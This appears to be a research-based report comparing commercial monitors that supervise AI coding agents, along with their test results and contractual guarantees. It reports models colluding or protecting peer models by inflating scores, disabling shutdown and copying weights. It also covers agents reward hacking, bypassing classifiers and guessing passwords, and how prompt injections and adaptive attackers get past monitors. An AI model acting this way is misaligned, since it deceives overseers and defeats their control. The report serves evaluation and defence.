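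To reduce misses, a company would need a second monitor that judged every action and could block it on its own. A harmful action would then have to get past both monitors. The company would pay for two full reviews of each action and would also get more false alarms. If each monitor blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, the two together could block up to 0.8%.

Buying from an independent firm also doesn't guarantee that the monitor and the agent are different models, so buyers also need to check which models do the judging. Watcher's standard configuration uses GPT-5.6 Luna for the first check and Opus 4.7 for the final decision. A developer who uses it to supervise Codex running on GPT-5.6 Luna, or Claude Code running on Opus 4.7, would have the same model as agent and as part of the monitor.

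#### From fixed claims to agents' actions

All three studies tested answers to questions or judgements of fixed material, so none measured how often a monitor approves a working agent's mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may correlate more when one model judges what another has produced. They also turned off written reasoning in the six models where it was optional, whereas the monitors in auto mode and Auto-review reason before some or all of their decisions. For these reasons, 0.26 is not a reliable estimate for a Claude model watching a GPT agent, or the reverse.

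Some shared errors come from missing information, however different the models are. In the permission tests by Yang and colleagues, most of the out-of-scope actions broke a rule that nobody had stated. A monitor from another vendor that received the same input wouldn't be told the rule either. Extra information, such as the company's own list of who owns which files, could help it do better, but a monitor from the agent's maker could use that information too.

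The evidence supports choosing a monitor mainly for its accuracy on the agent's real mistakes, and preferring one from a different model family than the agent's when two candidates are about equally accurate. These results don't affect other reasons to buy from an outside firm, such as needing one monitor for several companies' agents.

### Does a model go easy on its own actions?

Using the same model as both agent and monitor can cause a further problem if the model judges an action in the conversation where it took that action. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studied this with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic.

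Researchers showed a model the same action in different ways. In the baseline, the action appeared in a new conversation as something a user had submitted for review. In the other versions, the model rated the action either in the same response that produced it or one turn later, when it appeared as the model's own earlier output. Models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presented it as their own, which the researchers call *self-attribution bias*.

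The effect made models worse at telling good work from bad. In one test, models wrote fixes for real software problems and then rated them. When they did the rating in a new conversation, they rated a working fix above a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when they rated a fix from their own previous turn, and to 89% when they rated it in the same response that contained it. The ratings of working fixes hardly changed, but the ratings of faulty ones rose.

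The researchers also tested whether a model would approve insecure code it had written after following a prompt injection. In one setting, it was five times as likely to approve the code when the conversation presented the code as its own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself. The opposite reversal also occurred, but five to ten times less often.

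Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect by itself. The bias came mainly from where the action appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had produced the action itself. Letting models reason more did not reliably reduce the bias.

If testers use a fixed set of actions that people or other models produced, the bias may be weak or absent, in which case the test will overstate how well the monitor judges its own work.

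A new conversation avoids the bias, since that was the baseline the researchers measured it against, but it doesn't remove shared errors. If the model has no information that the team uses those branches, starting a new conversation won't supply it.

#### How the three products compare

Auto-review comes close to the safer arrangement because its reviewer reads a record of the session instead of continuing the first agent's conversation. Watcher's models also judge from outside the agent, as does auto mode's monitor when Claude Code itself sends the review request. None of these designs relies on the agent to judge whether its own last action was safe.

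Auto mode's newer server-side check is harder to assess because it is part of the session's ordinary requests. A buyer would need to ask which model gives the verdict and whether that model receives the tool calls as its own earlier turns or as a separate record to review. The answers matter most if the agent and the monitor are the same model, which can happen when a developer chooses Claude Sonnet 5, auto mode's default monitor, as the agent.

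Khullar and colleagues give buyers a reason to prefer separate contexts, but they did not test any of these products. They wrote their own monitoring instructions and used models that were mostly a generation or more behind today's. Anthropic's monitor, for example, has detailed rules about what a user has authorised, which might or might not reduce the bias.

### What would count as collusion?

Self-attribution bias and collusion can have the same result, a monitor that approves what it should block. To choose a remedy, a buyer or researcher needs to know which of these is happening:

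- **Deliberate coordination:** the agent and the monitor pursue a shared goal. The monitor might recognise the agent as a copy of itself, work out that deleting the branches serves that goal, and approve.
- **A disposition to protect other models:** the monitor approves the deletion because reporting it might get the agent shut down. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or even know.
- **Leniency without intent:** the monitor underrates the danger because of how the action appears in its input, or because it resembles the monitor's own work. Self-attribution bias is an example, and it isn't collusion.

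Control researchers worry most about deliberate coordination. Khullar and colleagues describe the concern that scheming models might decline to report actions they attribute to copies of themselves. Their results probably have a different cause, but they show that ordinary models can fail in some of the same ways.

Agents can coordinate without permission. In the Hugging Face incident, they sent more than 70,000 messages and files through their message board, according to Redwood Research. OpenAI traces the board's origins to training runs in May and June 2026, many of which did not allow agents to communicate. But these agents were working on similar tasks, and none had the job of supervising the others.

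AI agents can coordinate without exchanging messages. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), agents running on the model DeepSeek-R1 set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. They tended towards tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without making an agreement, even when instructed not to collude. The researchers could also make the agents much more or less collusive without another model detecting the change from the agents' written reasoning.

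The pricing experiments are only partly comparable to monitoring. High prices benefited every firm in the market, so keeping them high served each agent's assigned task. If a monitor's task is to judge actions correctly, approving a bad action doesn't serve that task. The monitor would need some other goal to have a reason to approve it, and the pricing experiments don't show that monitors have one.

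### Do models protect other models?

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) offers more direct evidence of models protecting one another. It tested eight models on ordinary tasks in which honest work would lead to another model's shutdown. All eight sometimes protected the other model without being told to, a behaviour the study calls *peer-preservation*.

In one version, a "critic agent" marked another model's answers, which the researchers had designed so that an honest score would fall below the threshold for keeping that model in service. The critic also learned how well the two had worked together in the past. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that critics sometimes inflated the scores to keep the other model above the threshold. Some critics changed the scores only when they thought nobody was watching. In other versions,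 critics disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the other model's weights to a different server.

Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the other model had been a good collaborator. Protection was weaker but still present when the other model had been uncooperative. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly, refusing to complete tasks that would cause a shutdown and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal.

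One objection is that such experiments push models into misbehaving. Kahn describes Google DeepMind research that found earlier cases of models resisting shutdown depended largely on instructions that stressed the importance of the goal. Without that language, the behaviour almost disappeared. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's instructions contained no such language.

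*Peer Preservation in LLMs* replicated the experiments with five of the models. Most trends went in the same direction as in the original, but the sizes of the effects were less certain. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original figures, while some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, so the 99.7% figure is a poor guide to what that model does now.

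The replication then replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the rates of misbehaviour did not differ significantly between the human and the AI. The samples were small, so the test could have missed a modest difference, but the result counts against the idea that models are loyal to AIs in particular. They may be reluctant to get anyone removed. Song told Kahn that her team did not know the cause. The possibilities the team listed included role-playing and models applying an idea of harm from safety training too broadly.

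#### What this means for a monitor

Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), from the research centre behind the original study, warns that a monitor with this tendency could become "reluctant to flag failures or recommend shutdown". That is a reasonable concern for a supervisor that can shut an agent down, as some Microsoft tools can, and for an after-the-fact monitor that knows a bad report could lead the company to retire the agent.

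The risk that a monitor will take the agent's side is less of a concern when the monitor judges one command at a time. When auto mode blocks the agent from deleting the branches, the agent looks for a safer route and the session continues. The monitor's usual input doesn't include information that the agent has been a good colleague or that a denial will end the agent's existence, both of which were central to the experiments.

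The effect of an open refusal like Claude Haiku 4.5's would also depend on the product. If auto mode's monitor refuses to answer, Claude Code blocks the action and the user loses some time. If an after-the-fact monitor refuses to write a report, the security team might never hear about the incident unless the product treats a refusal as an alert.

Reasoning settings and model size may also affect peer-preservation, but the replication found no simple rule. More reasoning reduced peer-preservation in GPT-5.2 and increased it in Gemini 3 Flash. Among five Qwen models, smaller ones generally showed more peer-preservation, though unevenly. This matters because vendors often use small models or low reasoning settings to keep monitoring cheap.

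*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) proposes removing model names from everything a supervising model reads. The proposal is for a system that grades political statements, and Dietrich offers no experiments to support it. Two of the results above suggest that this wouldn't be enough. Khullar and colleagues found that stating who wrote something had little effect on self-attribution bias, and the replication found similar protection for people and AIs. It seems more promising to leave out the agent's past relationship with the monitor and the consequences of a bad report, since a monitor can decide whether the programmer authorised a deletion without knowing either.

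The miss rates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo Research have published, described above, don't show whether a monitor would collude with an agent. Those tests varied the actions, whereas a collusion test would keep the action the same and change what the monitor believes about the agent or about the consequences of reporting it. Buyers should ask for that result separately, even if the monitor has a low miss rate on ordinary mistakes.

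### A strict reviewer may not stop cheating from spreading

There is also some evidence that a model can be strict with copies of itself. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on *reward hacking*, or getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. Agents received programming problems with one incorrect test that correct code would fail. The instructions told them not to write code just to get past the test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

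In one experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna reviewed code from other agents running on the same model and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. This counts against the simple idea that a model will favour its own copies. But the conditions were good for the reviewer, because it was a separate agent and the cheats were visible in the code. An overeager deletion is harder to judge, because whether it breaks a rule depends on what the user meant.

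The strict reviewer made almost no mistakes, but it still didn't stop the cheating. Other agents could see the cheat in a shared record. It was labelled as rejected in almost every case, but the record still showed them a method that passed the faulty test. Of the 172 agents that saw the cheat, 59 (34%) then cheated themselves. In an earlier experiment, only 7% of agents working alone had cheated.

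Experiments suggest that when agents share a workspace, one missed cheat can lead to many more attempts. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In most of these experiments, an automatic test accepted the cheat, not an AI reviewer. A monitor's miss rate doesn't reflect these further attempts because it counts each miss equally.

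The spread of cheating depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even when it could see an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But the cheating didn't carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and tested only programming problems, so the results don't show how often cheating would start by itself in a company.

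The timing of a warning made a large difference. After an honest agent's warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the record hadn't yet labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if the record already showed it as accepted. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. A monitor that reviews work after the fact is like that audit. Even if it catches a cheat, most agents that read the corrected record may still copy the cheat, so a company may also need to remove it from the agents' shared files. Vaid leaves it to future research to test whether removing a rejected cheat would work.

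## How do the products hold up against deliberate attack?

Either an outsider or the agent itself might try to get a harmful action past a monitor. An outsider can plant instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a project file. In the case of the old branches, an outsider might use the project's documentation to hide an instruction to delete them, while an agent acting on its own account might falsely claim that the programmer had already approved the deletion. The vendors have published many test results on attacks by outsiders, mostly favourable to their products, but far fewer on attacks by the agent itself.

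### Defences against planted instructions

An attacker's text does no harm until the agent acts on it, so a developer can intervene before the agent reads the text or after it proposes an action. Anthropic does both. A probe scans incoming content, and a monitor evaluates the resulting action without reading that content. In the system card (safety report) released with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic says the two layers "fail independently".

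If the probe and the monitor fail independently, their miss rates multiply. Suppose the probe misses 20% of attacks and the monitor, on its own, would approve the harmful action in 10% of attacks. Then 2% of attacks would succeed. But two layers can act at different points and still fail on the same attacks. The probe may miss a planted instruction because it closely resembles ordinary work, and the monitor may approve the resulting action because it looks routine. In the worst case, the probe would miss every attack that the monitor would also miss, and 10% would succeed. The system card reports how often attacks beat both layers together, but not how often they beat the monitor alone, so outsiders can't check whether the failures are independent.

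OpenAI relies on the sandbox and on a reviewer that reads relevant tool outputs. These outputs may let the reviewer detect that an idea came from a web page and not from the user, which Anthropic's monitor can't do. But they can also expose the reviewer to the attacker's text. OpenAI warns that the reviewer can make mistakes, "especially in adversarial or unusual contexts".

Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases involving remote code execution, stolen secrets or uploads to outside addresses. The figure drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. They say the reviewer mostly allowed these extra cases because they weren't serious enough to deny, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed. For a team worried about losing its branches, 90.2% is the more relevant figure because it includes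 deletions.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

The most direct comparison of the two products comes from Trajectory Labs, an outside firm that Anthropic commissioned. It tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex that were current on 17 July 2026, using 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Each scenario ran 10 times, for 720 attempts per configuration. An attack succeeded if it would have led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud. Anthropic published the results in August:

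| Configuration | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Anthropic's latest models with no approval step | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access and no review | 19.03% |

Anthropic paid for the test and used the results to promote its own product, but the comparison has some safeguards against bias. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios, and Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting. The 5.83% figure may be out of date because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published.

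Trajectory Labs also ran both products with its own browser tools, so the test left out the protections in each company's browser extension. Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded more often against OpenAI's models on browser tasks, so a Codex customer who uses OpenAI's extension might be better protected than these figures suggest.

The attackers had optimised their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not among those tested. This could have favoured either company. Attacks that worked on one Claude model might transfer more easily to another Claude model than to Sol, which would make Anthropic's result more impressive. But Anthropic may have trained its newer models to resist the kinds of attack that worked on the older one.

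Either way, the attacks were not tailored to the tested models. This matters because models targeted in a red-teaming contest typically do worse on the resulting attacks than other models do, as Anthropic notes in its later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

### How much did the monitors contribute?

With no approval step, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time. If that average covers the same three models, about 2 of 2,160 attempts succeeded, which left auto mode about two attacks to stop. Even if auto mode had no effect, there would be roughly a one in four chance that both successes fell in the runs without it.

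So the test is good evidence that the newer Claude models resist these attacks, but almost no evidence about the monitor. Anthropic also says the results are best viewed as a measurement of the underlying model, though its stated reason is that the browser protections were missing.

The Codex results are more informative about the safeguards, because far more attacks got past the model. Of 720 attacks on Sol, 137 (19.03%) succeeded with full access and 42 (5.83%) with Auto-review, a drop of about 69%. The sandbox may account for some of that drop, since full access turns it off too.

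If the reviewer had stopped 99.3% of the 137 attacks, the rate OpenAI reports, only about one would have succeeded instead of 42. These attacks may have been harder to recognise than OpenAI's synthetic cases, or many of the harmful actions may never have reached the reviewer. OpenAI says calls to connected outside tools go to review only if the tool's labels or the user's settings require approval. The Trajectory Labs browser tools were connected outside tools, but Anthropic doesn't say how the testers configured them. A company that connects its own tools to Codex should check which calls trigger a review.

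The Opus 5 system card has better evidence for auto mode. Anthropic ran attacks by professional red-teamers in 129 browser environments, with 10 attempts in each. Against Claude Opus 4.8, 31.5% of the attempts (about 406) succeeded without safeguards, and 0.08% (one) succeeded with auto mode on. The rate fell from 29.7% to zero for Claude Mythos 5 and from 3.7% to zero for Opus 5.

The browser test used the probe and the monitor together, so it can't show how much each contributed. In other tests, the probe alone had a smaller effect, cutting the success rate of attacks against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09% in coding tasks and from 7.14% to 5.11% in tasks where the agent controlled a desktop computer. The monitor therefore probably accounted for much of the reduction in the browser test, though the attacks were different.

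### What zero successes can rule out

After 0 successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could still be above zero, with a 95% upper bound of about 0.4%. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is roughly 3/n.

However, the ten runs of each scenario are not fully independent. The agent gets the same task and reads the same planted text each time, so an attack that fails once will probably fail again. If every scenario always gave the same result, the test would contain only 72 independent observations, and the bound would be about 4%. The right figure lies between that and the bound that treats every run as independent. Testing three Claude models doesn't narrow the range much, because all three faced the same 72 scenarios.

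The difference matters because an outsider can reach many agents at once. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. If an agent read the email in each inbox, a success rate of 0.4% would mean about 4 compromised agents on average, and a rate of 4% would mean about 40.

The comparison with Codex has a similar weakness. A gap of 42 successes to none is unlikely to be chance if the runs are independent, but those 42 successes could have come from as few as five scenarios.

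Both bounds also assume that future attacks will be drawn at random from the same pool as the 72 scenarios, but a real attacker would look for attacks that work.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test set measures how well a product resists existing attacks. An *adaptive* attacker studies the product's responses and changes the attack until it succeeds. Anthropic warns that fixed sets "can provide a false sense of security", and its own results are an example.

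Gray Swan, a security firm, has an automated attacker called Shade that learns to improve its prompt injections. Anthropic reports results for two versions of it on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan trained the newer version for longer and on a wider variety of attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before acting:

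| Model | Earlier attacker, no probe | Stronger attacker, no probe | Earlier attacker, with probe | Stronger attacker, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 0.39% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 0.09% | 15.76% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 2.05% | 12.80% |

Against the stronger attacker, Opus 5 was less safe than Fable 5.1, although it had looked much safer in the earlier results. The probe still blocked most of the successful attacks on Opus 5, but it now blocked only about a fifth of those on Sonnet 5.

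Anthropic's other safety filters sent many of these requests to the older Opus 4.8, which complicates the results. In Fable 5.1's test against the stronger attacker, every successful attack occurred when Opus 4.8 was responding. But some attacks also succeeded when Opus 5 handled the request itself.

These tests did not include auto mode's monitor, so the figures are not success rates against auto mode. A rough calculation suggests some attacks could still succeed with the monitor in place. In March, Anthropic's monitor missed 5.7% of synthetic data leaks. If it missed the same share of the harmful actions behind the 18.21%, and its errors were independent of the probe's, about 1% of attempts would succeed, or about two in 200 attempts at each scenario.

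Anthropic considers the stronger attacker a useful stress test but not a realistic threat. Shade trains on the same scenarios it will attack and gets 200 tries at each, whereas real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. This objection is fair for one company's private system but weaker for products that anyone can install, because an attacker can practise on a private copy without the victim seeing the failures. OpenAI also publishes the reviewer's default policy, which helps both outside testers and attackers. An attacker still can't rehearse the victim's exact request, files and settings, so the real risk probably lies between the two sets of results.

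People also find new attacks when they have enough attempts. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a public contest that Gray Swan designed with British and American government institutes and several AI companies. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and no model withstood them all. Participants tried to hijack an agent without the user noticing, so a user who reads only the agent's final message may not be much of a safeguard. The contest tested models, not products that supervise agents.

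Gray Swan turned attacks from its contests into a benchmark. In July, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, but an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%, according to Anthropic. After Gray Swan added newer scenarios and attacks, the 15-attempt figure for Opus 5 rose to 4.8%. The testing conditions also changed, so newer attacks may not explain the whole increase.

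In the summer, Cat Wu of Anthropic said "we've pretty much mitigated every attack" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Willison agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but he treats accidents and prompt injection as separate problems and wants "more independent confirmation" that Anthropic has solved prompt injection. Later in August, Willison (2026) relayed security researcher Johann Rehberger's report of an attack on auto mode that succeeded in most attempts.

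Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm if an attacker took control, so that safety doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

### When the agent is the adversary

Agents already sometimes try to get around their restrictions. During internal use of Opus 5, Anthropic caught some attempts to bypass safety classifiers and network restrictions. In one case, an early version of the model guessed passwords after it was accidentally logged out of a service. These incidents don't prove that the model was scheming, but a monitor has to handle such attempts whatever the motive.

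An agent can influence a monitor only through what the monitor reads, so Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the monitor's input. The March design also removes the descriptions that the agent attaches to its tool calls. According to Anthropic, the monitor trusts only outside servers that were linked to the project when the session began, so an agent can't make a server trusted by linking it partway through.

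OpenAI's reviewer reads the agent's visible messages, which gives the agent more opportunity to persuade it. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI watches for Codex trying to game the reviewer and stops the agent after repeated denials. The count of consecutive denials resets whenever the reviewer doesn't deny a request, so OpenAI also counts denials over the last 50 reviews. Its human and automated red-teamers still found cases where the reviewer could be misled into approving commands.

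OpenAI also reports that Auto-review caught 96.1% of sessions on the hard version of the MonitoringBench benchmark, a result that may bear on hostile agents. This count is generous because a session counts as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it, even if it would have allowed the most harmful one.

The prompt-injection results apply only in part to an agent that is itself the attacker. A monitor can block a visibly harmful action whatever the motive, but an outsider usually has to write the injected instructions in advance, without seeing the programmer's request or the monitor's decisions. The agent sees both and can wait for a good moment to act.

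A hostile agent would also face fewer defences. There would be no planted text for the probe to detect. The maker also couldn't rely on the model's own resistance, which stopped nearly every attack on Claude in the Trajectory Labs test. Within auto mode, that would leave mainly the monitor, which had almost no attacks to stop in that test.

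## What do the vendors guarantee?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo Research all advertise how well their monitors work, but none of them guarantees that a monitor will stop a dangerous action. Anthropic writes that auto mode relies on classification and therefore "does not eliminate risk", and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as "a guarantee of security", and they don't expect such systems ever to provide "deterministic guarantees".

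The vendors do offer narrower assurances, which fall into four kinds:

- **Enforced limits** are restrictions that ordinary software applies without any model's judgement, such as a sandbox or a fixed rule against a command. Logs belong here too, because software writes them whatever the monitor decides.
- **Measured rates** are results on a particular test set.
- **Process promises** concern the vendor's own conduct, such as hiring outside testers or fixing the weaknesses they find.
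- **Contractual remedies** are what a customer can claim if the product fails.

Suppose the programmer with the old branches wants assurance that the agent won't delete them from the team's server. A sandbox with no route to the server prevents the deletion as long as the sandbox holds. A supervising product with a 10% miss rate would let through about one in ten such deletions, if they resemble the ones in the test. Outside testing might lower that rate in a later version. A contract can't restore the branches, and at best refunds some of what the team paid.

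| | Auto mode | Auto-review | Watcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enforced limits** | Company-wide deny rules that run before the monitor; an optional sandbox | A sandbox with network access off by default | Fixed approve and deny rules, which the customer can extend |
| **Measured rates** | Missed 17% of real overeager actions in March and 11% of the commands shown to paid testers | Missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions | Missed 7.1% of synthetic high-severity failures |
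| **Process promises** | Testing by outside firms, followed by fixes | Continuing red-teaming by people and AI; published source code | Planned automatic search for the monitor's own errors |
| **Contractual remedies** | Liability capped at 12 months' fees for business customers | Liability capped at 12 months' fees | Liability capped at the fees paid or payable |

### A "hard deny" is still a judgement

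Some of the vendors' language makes a monitor's judgement sound like an enforced limit. For example, Anthropic says the monitor "is designed to never approve" a category of actions that includes data exfiltration. Anthropic calls such rules "hard denies", and they are the hard blocks described earlier.

But a hard deny is a rule written in ordinary English, which the monitor reads along with its other rules. It works only if the monitor recognises the action as exfiltration. If an agent uploads customer records and the monitor misclassifies the destination as one of the company's own servers, the rule won't block the upload. Such errors occur at a measured rate.

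For actions that must never run, Anthropic points administrators to a fixed list of rules that developers can't override and that Claude Code checks before the monitor. These rules are enforced, but they have a different weakness because they match a command's text and not its effect. Anthropic warns that a rule requiring approval for a certain command won't match the same command written slightly differently. A deny rule written the same way would presumably have the same gap. Customers who need something firmer can add their own script to inspect the whole command.

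A company probably needs both fixed rules and an AI reviewer. It can write fixed rules for the few commands it can name in advance, but no text pattern will pick out every upload that contains customer data. Trębacz and colleagues describe the same trade-off in Auto-review, which they say gives up determinism for expressivity.

An administrator can also remove the built-in rule against data exfiltration by accident. A custom list of hard denies replaces Anthropic's defaults, including that rule, unless the list contains a keyword that keeps them. Claude Code has a command that prints the rules in force, so a buyer can check this quickly.

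Logs need a similar check. Claude Code keeps a list of recently denied actions, but the list omits actions refused because the monitor returned no verdict. A security team that counts denials from this list will undercount the actions that Claude Code stopped.

### What fixed limits achieve, and what they cost

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, measured how much protection a coding agent's security settings provide. They built 23 programming tasks and planted misleading instructions or malicious components in the material the agent would use. They then ran the tasks in six products, including Claude Code and Codex, with each setting switched on and off where the product allowed it. Automatic checks recorded how much of the legitimate work the agent completed and how many of the attacker's intended effects occurred. The results below cover products that the researchers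 could test both ways:

| Setting | Attack effects that occurred, off → on | Checks of legitimate work passed, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| List of permitted commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Limits on which files the agent can touch | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |

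Network isolation nearly eliminated the attacks but reduced the share of work completed by 24.5 percentage points. Of the 162 checks that agents no longer passed, 161 required a network connection. Results on local code barely changed, with 437 of 480 checks passed without isolation and 436 with it, so a company whose agents work offline would lose very little.

In one of the tasks, the agent had to install software from an online registry, and the installation also sent data to the attacker. Isolation stopped both the installation and the data transfer. A company in that position might recover much of the lost work by allowing connections only to the registry.

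The list of forbidden commands slightly improved the agents' work because some of the attacks it blocked would have spoiled the result the user wanted, for example by getting a secret key copied into a report.

Results varied widely between products, which the averages don't show. Limits on file access cut attack effects in Codex from 100% to zero but made no difference in Claude Code, where the figure was 97.5% with the setting on or off. Lists of permitted commands worked better in Claude Code, where attack effects fell from 100% to 23.3%, than in Codex, where they fell only from 95% to 80%. In one run, an agent reached a forbidden program through a permitted one. Buyers can't assume that settings with similar names protect equally well.

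Zhu and colleagues also tested something closer to a monitor, a separate AI model that reviewed the products' permission requests. With this reviewer, 29.2% of the attack effects occurred, compared with 95.6% when the products approved everything automatically. Completed work also fell, from 95.4% to 77.1%. The share of attack effects that occurred despite the reviewer ranged from zero in Qwen Code to 81.7% in Codex. One likely reason is that the products differ in which actions they submit for approval, which would make this another problem of coverage. The reviewer was a Qwen model with instructions from the researchers, so these figures don't describe auto mode or Auto-review.

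The network result calls for particular caution because it comes from only two tasks, each run ten times per product and setting. All six products ran on GLM-5.2, and fewer attacks would have succeeded with the settings off if the model were better at resisting planted instructions. The researchers also prepared the attacks in advance, whereas a hostile agent could look for a way out as it worked. But a working network block should stop an upload whichever model attempts it, so I expect that part of the result to carry over to other models better than a monitor's miss rate does.

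Customers may also struggle to find out which limits they have. Zhu and colleagues looked for ten security mechanisms in each of 40 coding agents, or 400 combinations in all. They confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205 and absent in 83, but couldn't determine whether it was present in the other 112. Of the 205 confirmed mechanisms, 109 are off until the user turns them on. The researchers couldn't resolve 53% of the combinations for closed-source products, compared with 16% for open-source ones. They want vendors to publicly describe each mechanism for every version and show users which settings are in force.

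### A measured rate covers only what the test counted

Apollo Research advertises that Watcher catches 93% of high-severity failures and blocks fewer than 1% of harmless actions. The figures come from a synthetic test set of 1,965 tool calls in 900 sessions. The standard configuration caught 92.9% of the high-severity failures, including every one that Apollo had rated 9 or 10 for severity. The cheaper configuration caught 88.4%.

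"High-severity" here means a score of 8 to 10, and "harmless" means 1 to 3. The advertised rates leave out actions scored 4 to 7, although Watcher's standard settings are supposed to block anything from 6 upwards. Deleting the team's old branches may well score between 4 and 7, so the programmer can't treat the 93% as the chance that Watcher would block the deletion. Borderline cases are harder to judge than extreme ones, so the rate for 6s and 7s is probably lower.

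### Testing and updates

Outside testing is the best-documented promise about process. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research attacked auto mode and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had worked. Anthropic strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The monitor caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

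Because the attacks were unseen, this is good evidence that Anthropic fixed more than the specific examples Apollo had shared. Anthropic cautions that the 7% applies to this set of artificial attacks, not to real use.

OpenAI says that it is working to fix the cases in which red-teamers misled the reviewer, and that it tracks how often users override the reviewer's decisions. It has also published Auto-review's source code, so outsiders can inspect the design. Apollo Research says it is working on ways to find Watcher's misses and false alarms automatically.

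These are accounts of past work and present intentions, and a customer can't hold a vendor to them as it could to a contract. The products also change. Apollo Research's terms of service allow it to improve its models in ways that alter how the service works. In a May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI promised to notify customers of any update that materially reduced functionality, after which they had five business days to give notice of termination. If a change of model raised a monitor's miss rate from 10% to 15%, that might not count as a material reduction, and the customer might never know.

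Vendors' security audits don't measure how often a monitor misses dangerous actions, so a company can pass one whether its monitor misses 5% of them or 50%. Anthropic provides SOC 2 Type II reports, for which an auditor examines a company's controls for protecting its systems and customers' data. OpenAI's 2025 agreement offered customers a similar independent audit report once a year.

### What a customer can claim after a miss

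Suppose a company pays Anthropic $12,000 a year, and auto mode lets an agent delete a database that costs $200,000 to rebuild. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company could recover at most the $12,000 it paid over the previous 12 months. It might get nothing, because the terms exclude indirect damages, including lost data and lost profits. Anthropic also supplies its services "as is" and doesn't warrant that they are accurate or free of errors. It promises to defend customers only against certain intellectual property lawsuits.

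Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) apply instead to individuals who use Claude Code through a Free, Pro or Max plan. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' legal terms, quotes a liability cap of $100 or what the user paid over the past 12 months, whichever is greater.

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement had a similar cap but a somewhat stronger warranty. OpenAI promised that its services would "conform in all material respects with the Documentation". If that includes the Codex documentation, the warranty could help a customer whose sandbox allowed network connections that the documentation says are off. It would do little for a customer whose monitor missed a dangerous action, because the documentation already warns that the reviewer makes mistakes. OpenAI has since replaced this agreement with one dated 1 January 2026. According to ConductAtlas, the new agreement keeps the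 12-month cap and the exclusion of indirect damages. A buyer would need to check whether it also keeps the warranty.

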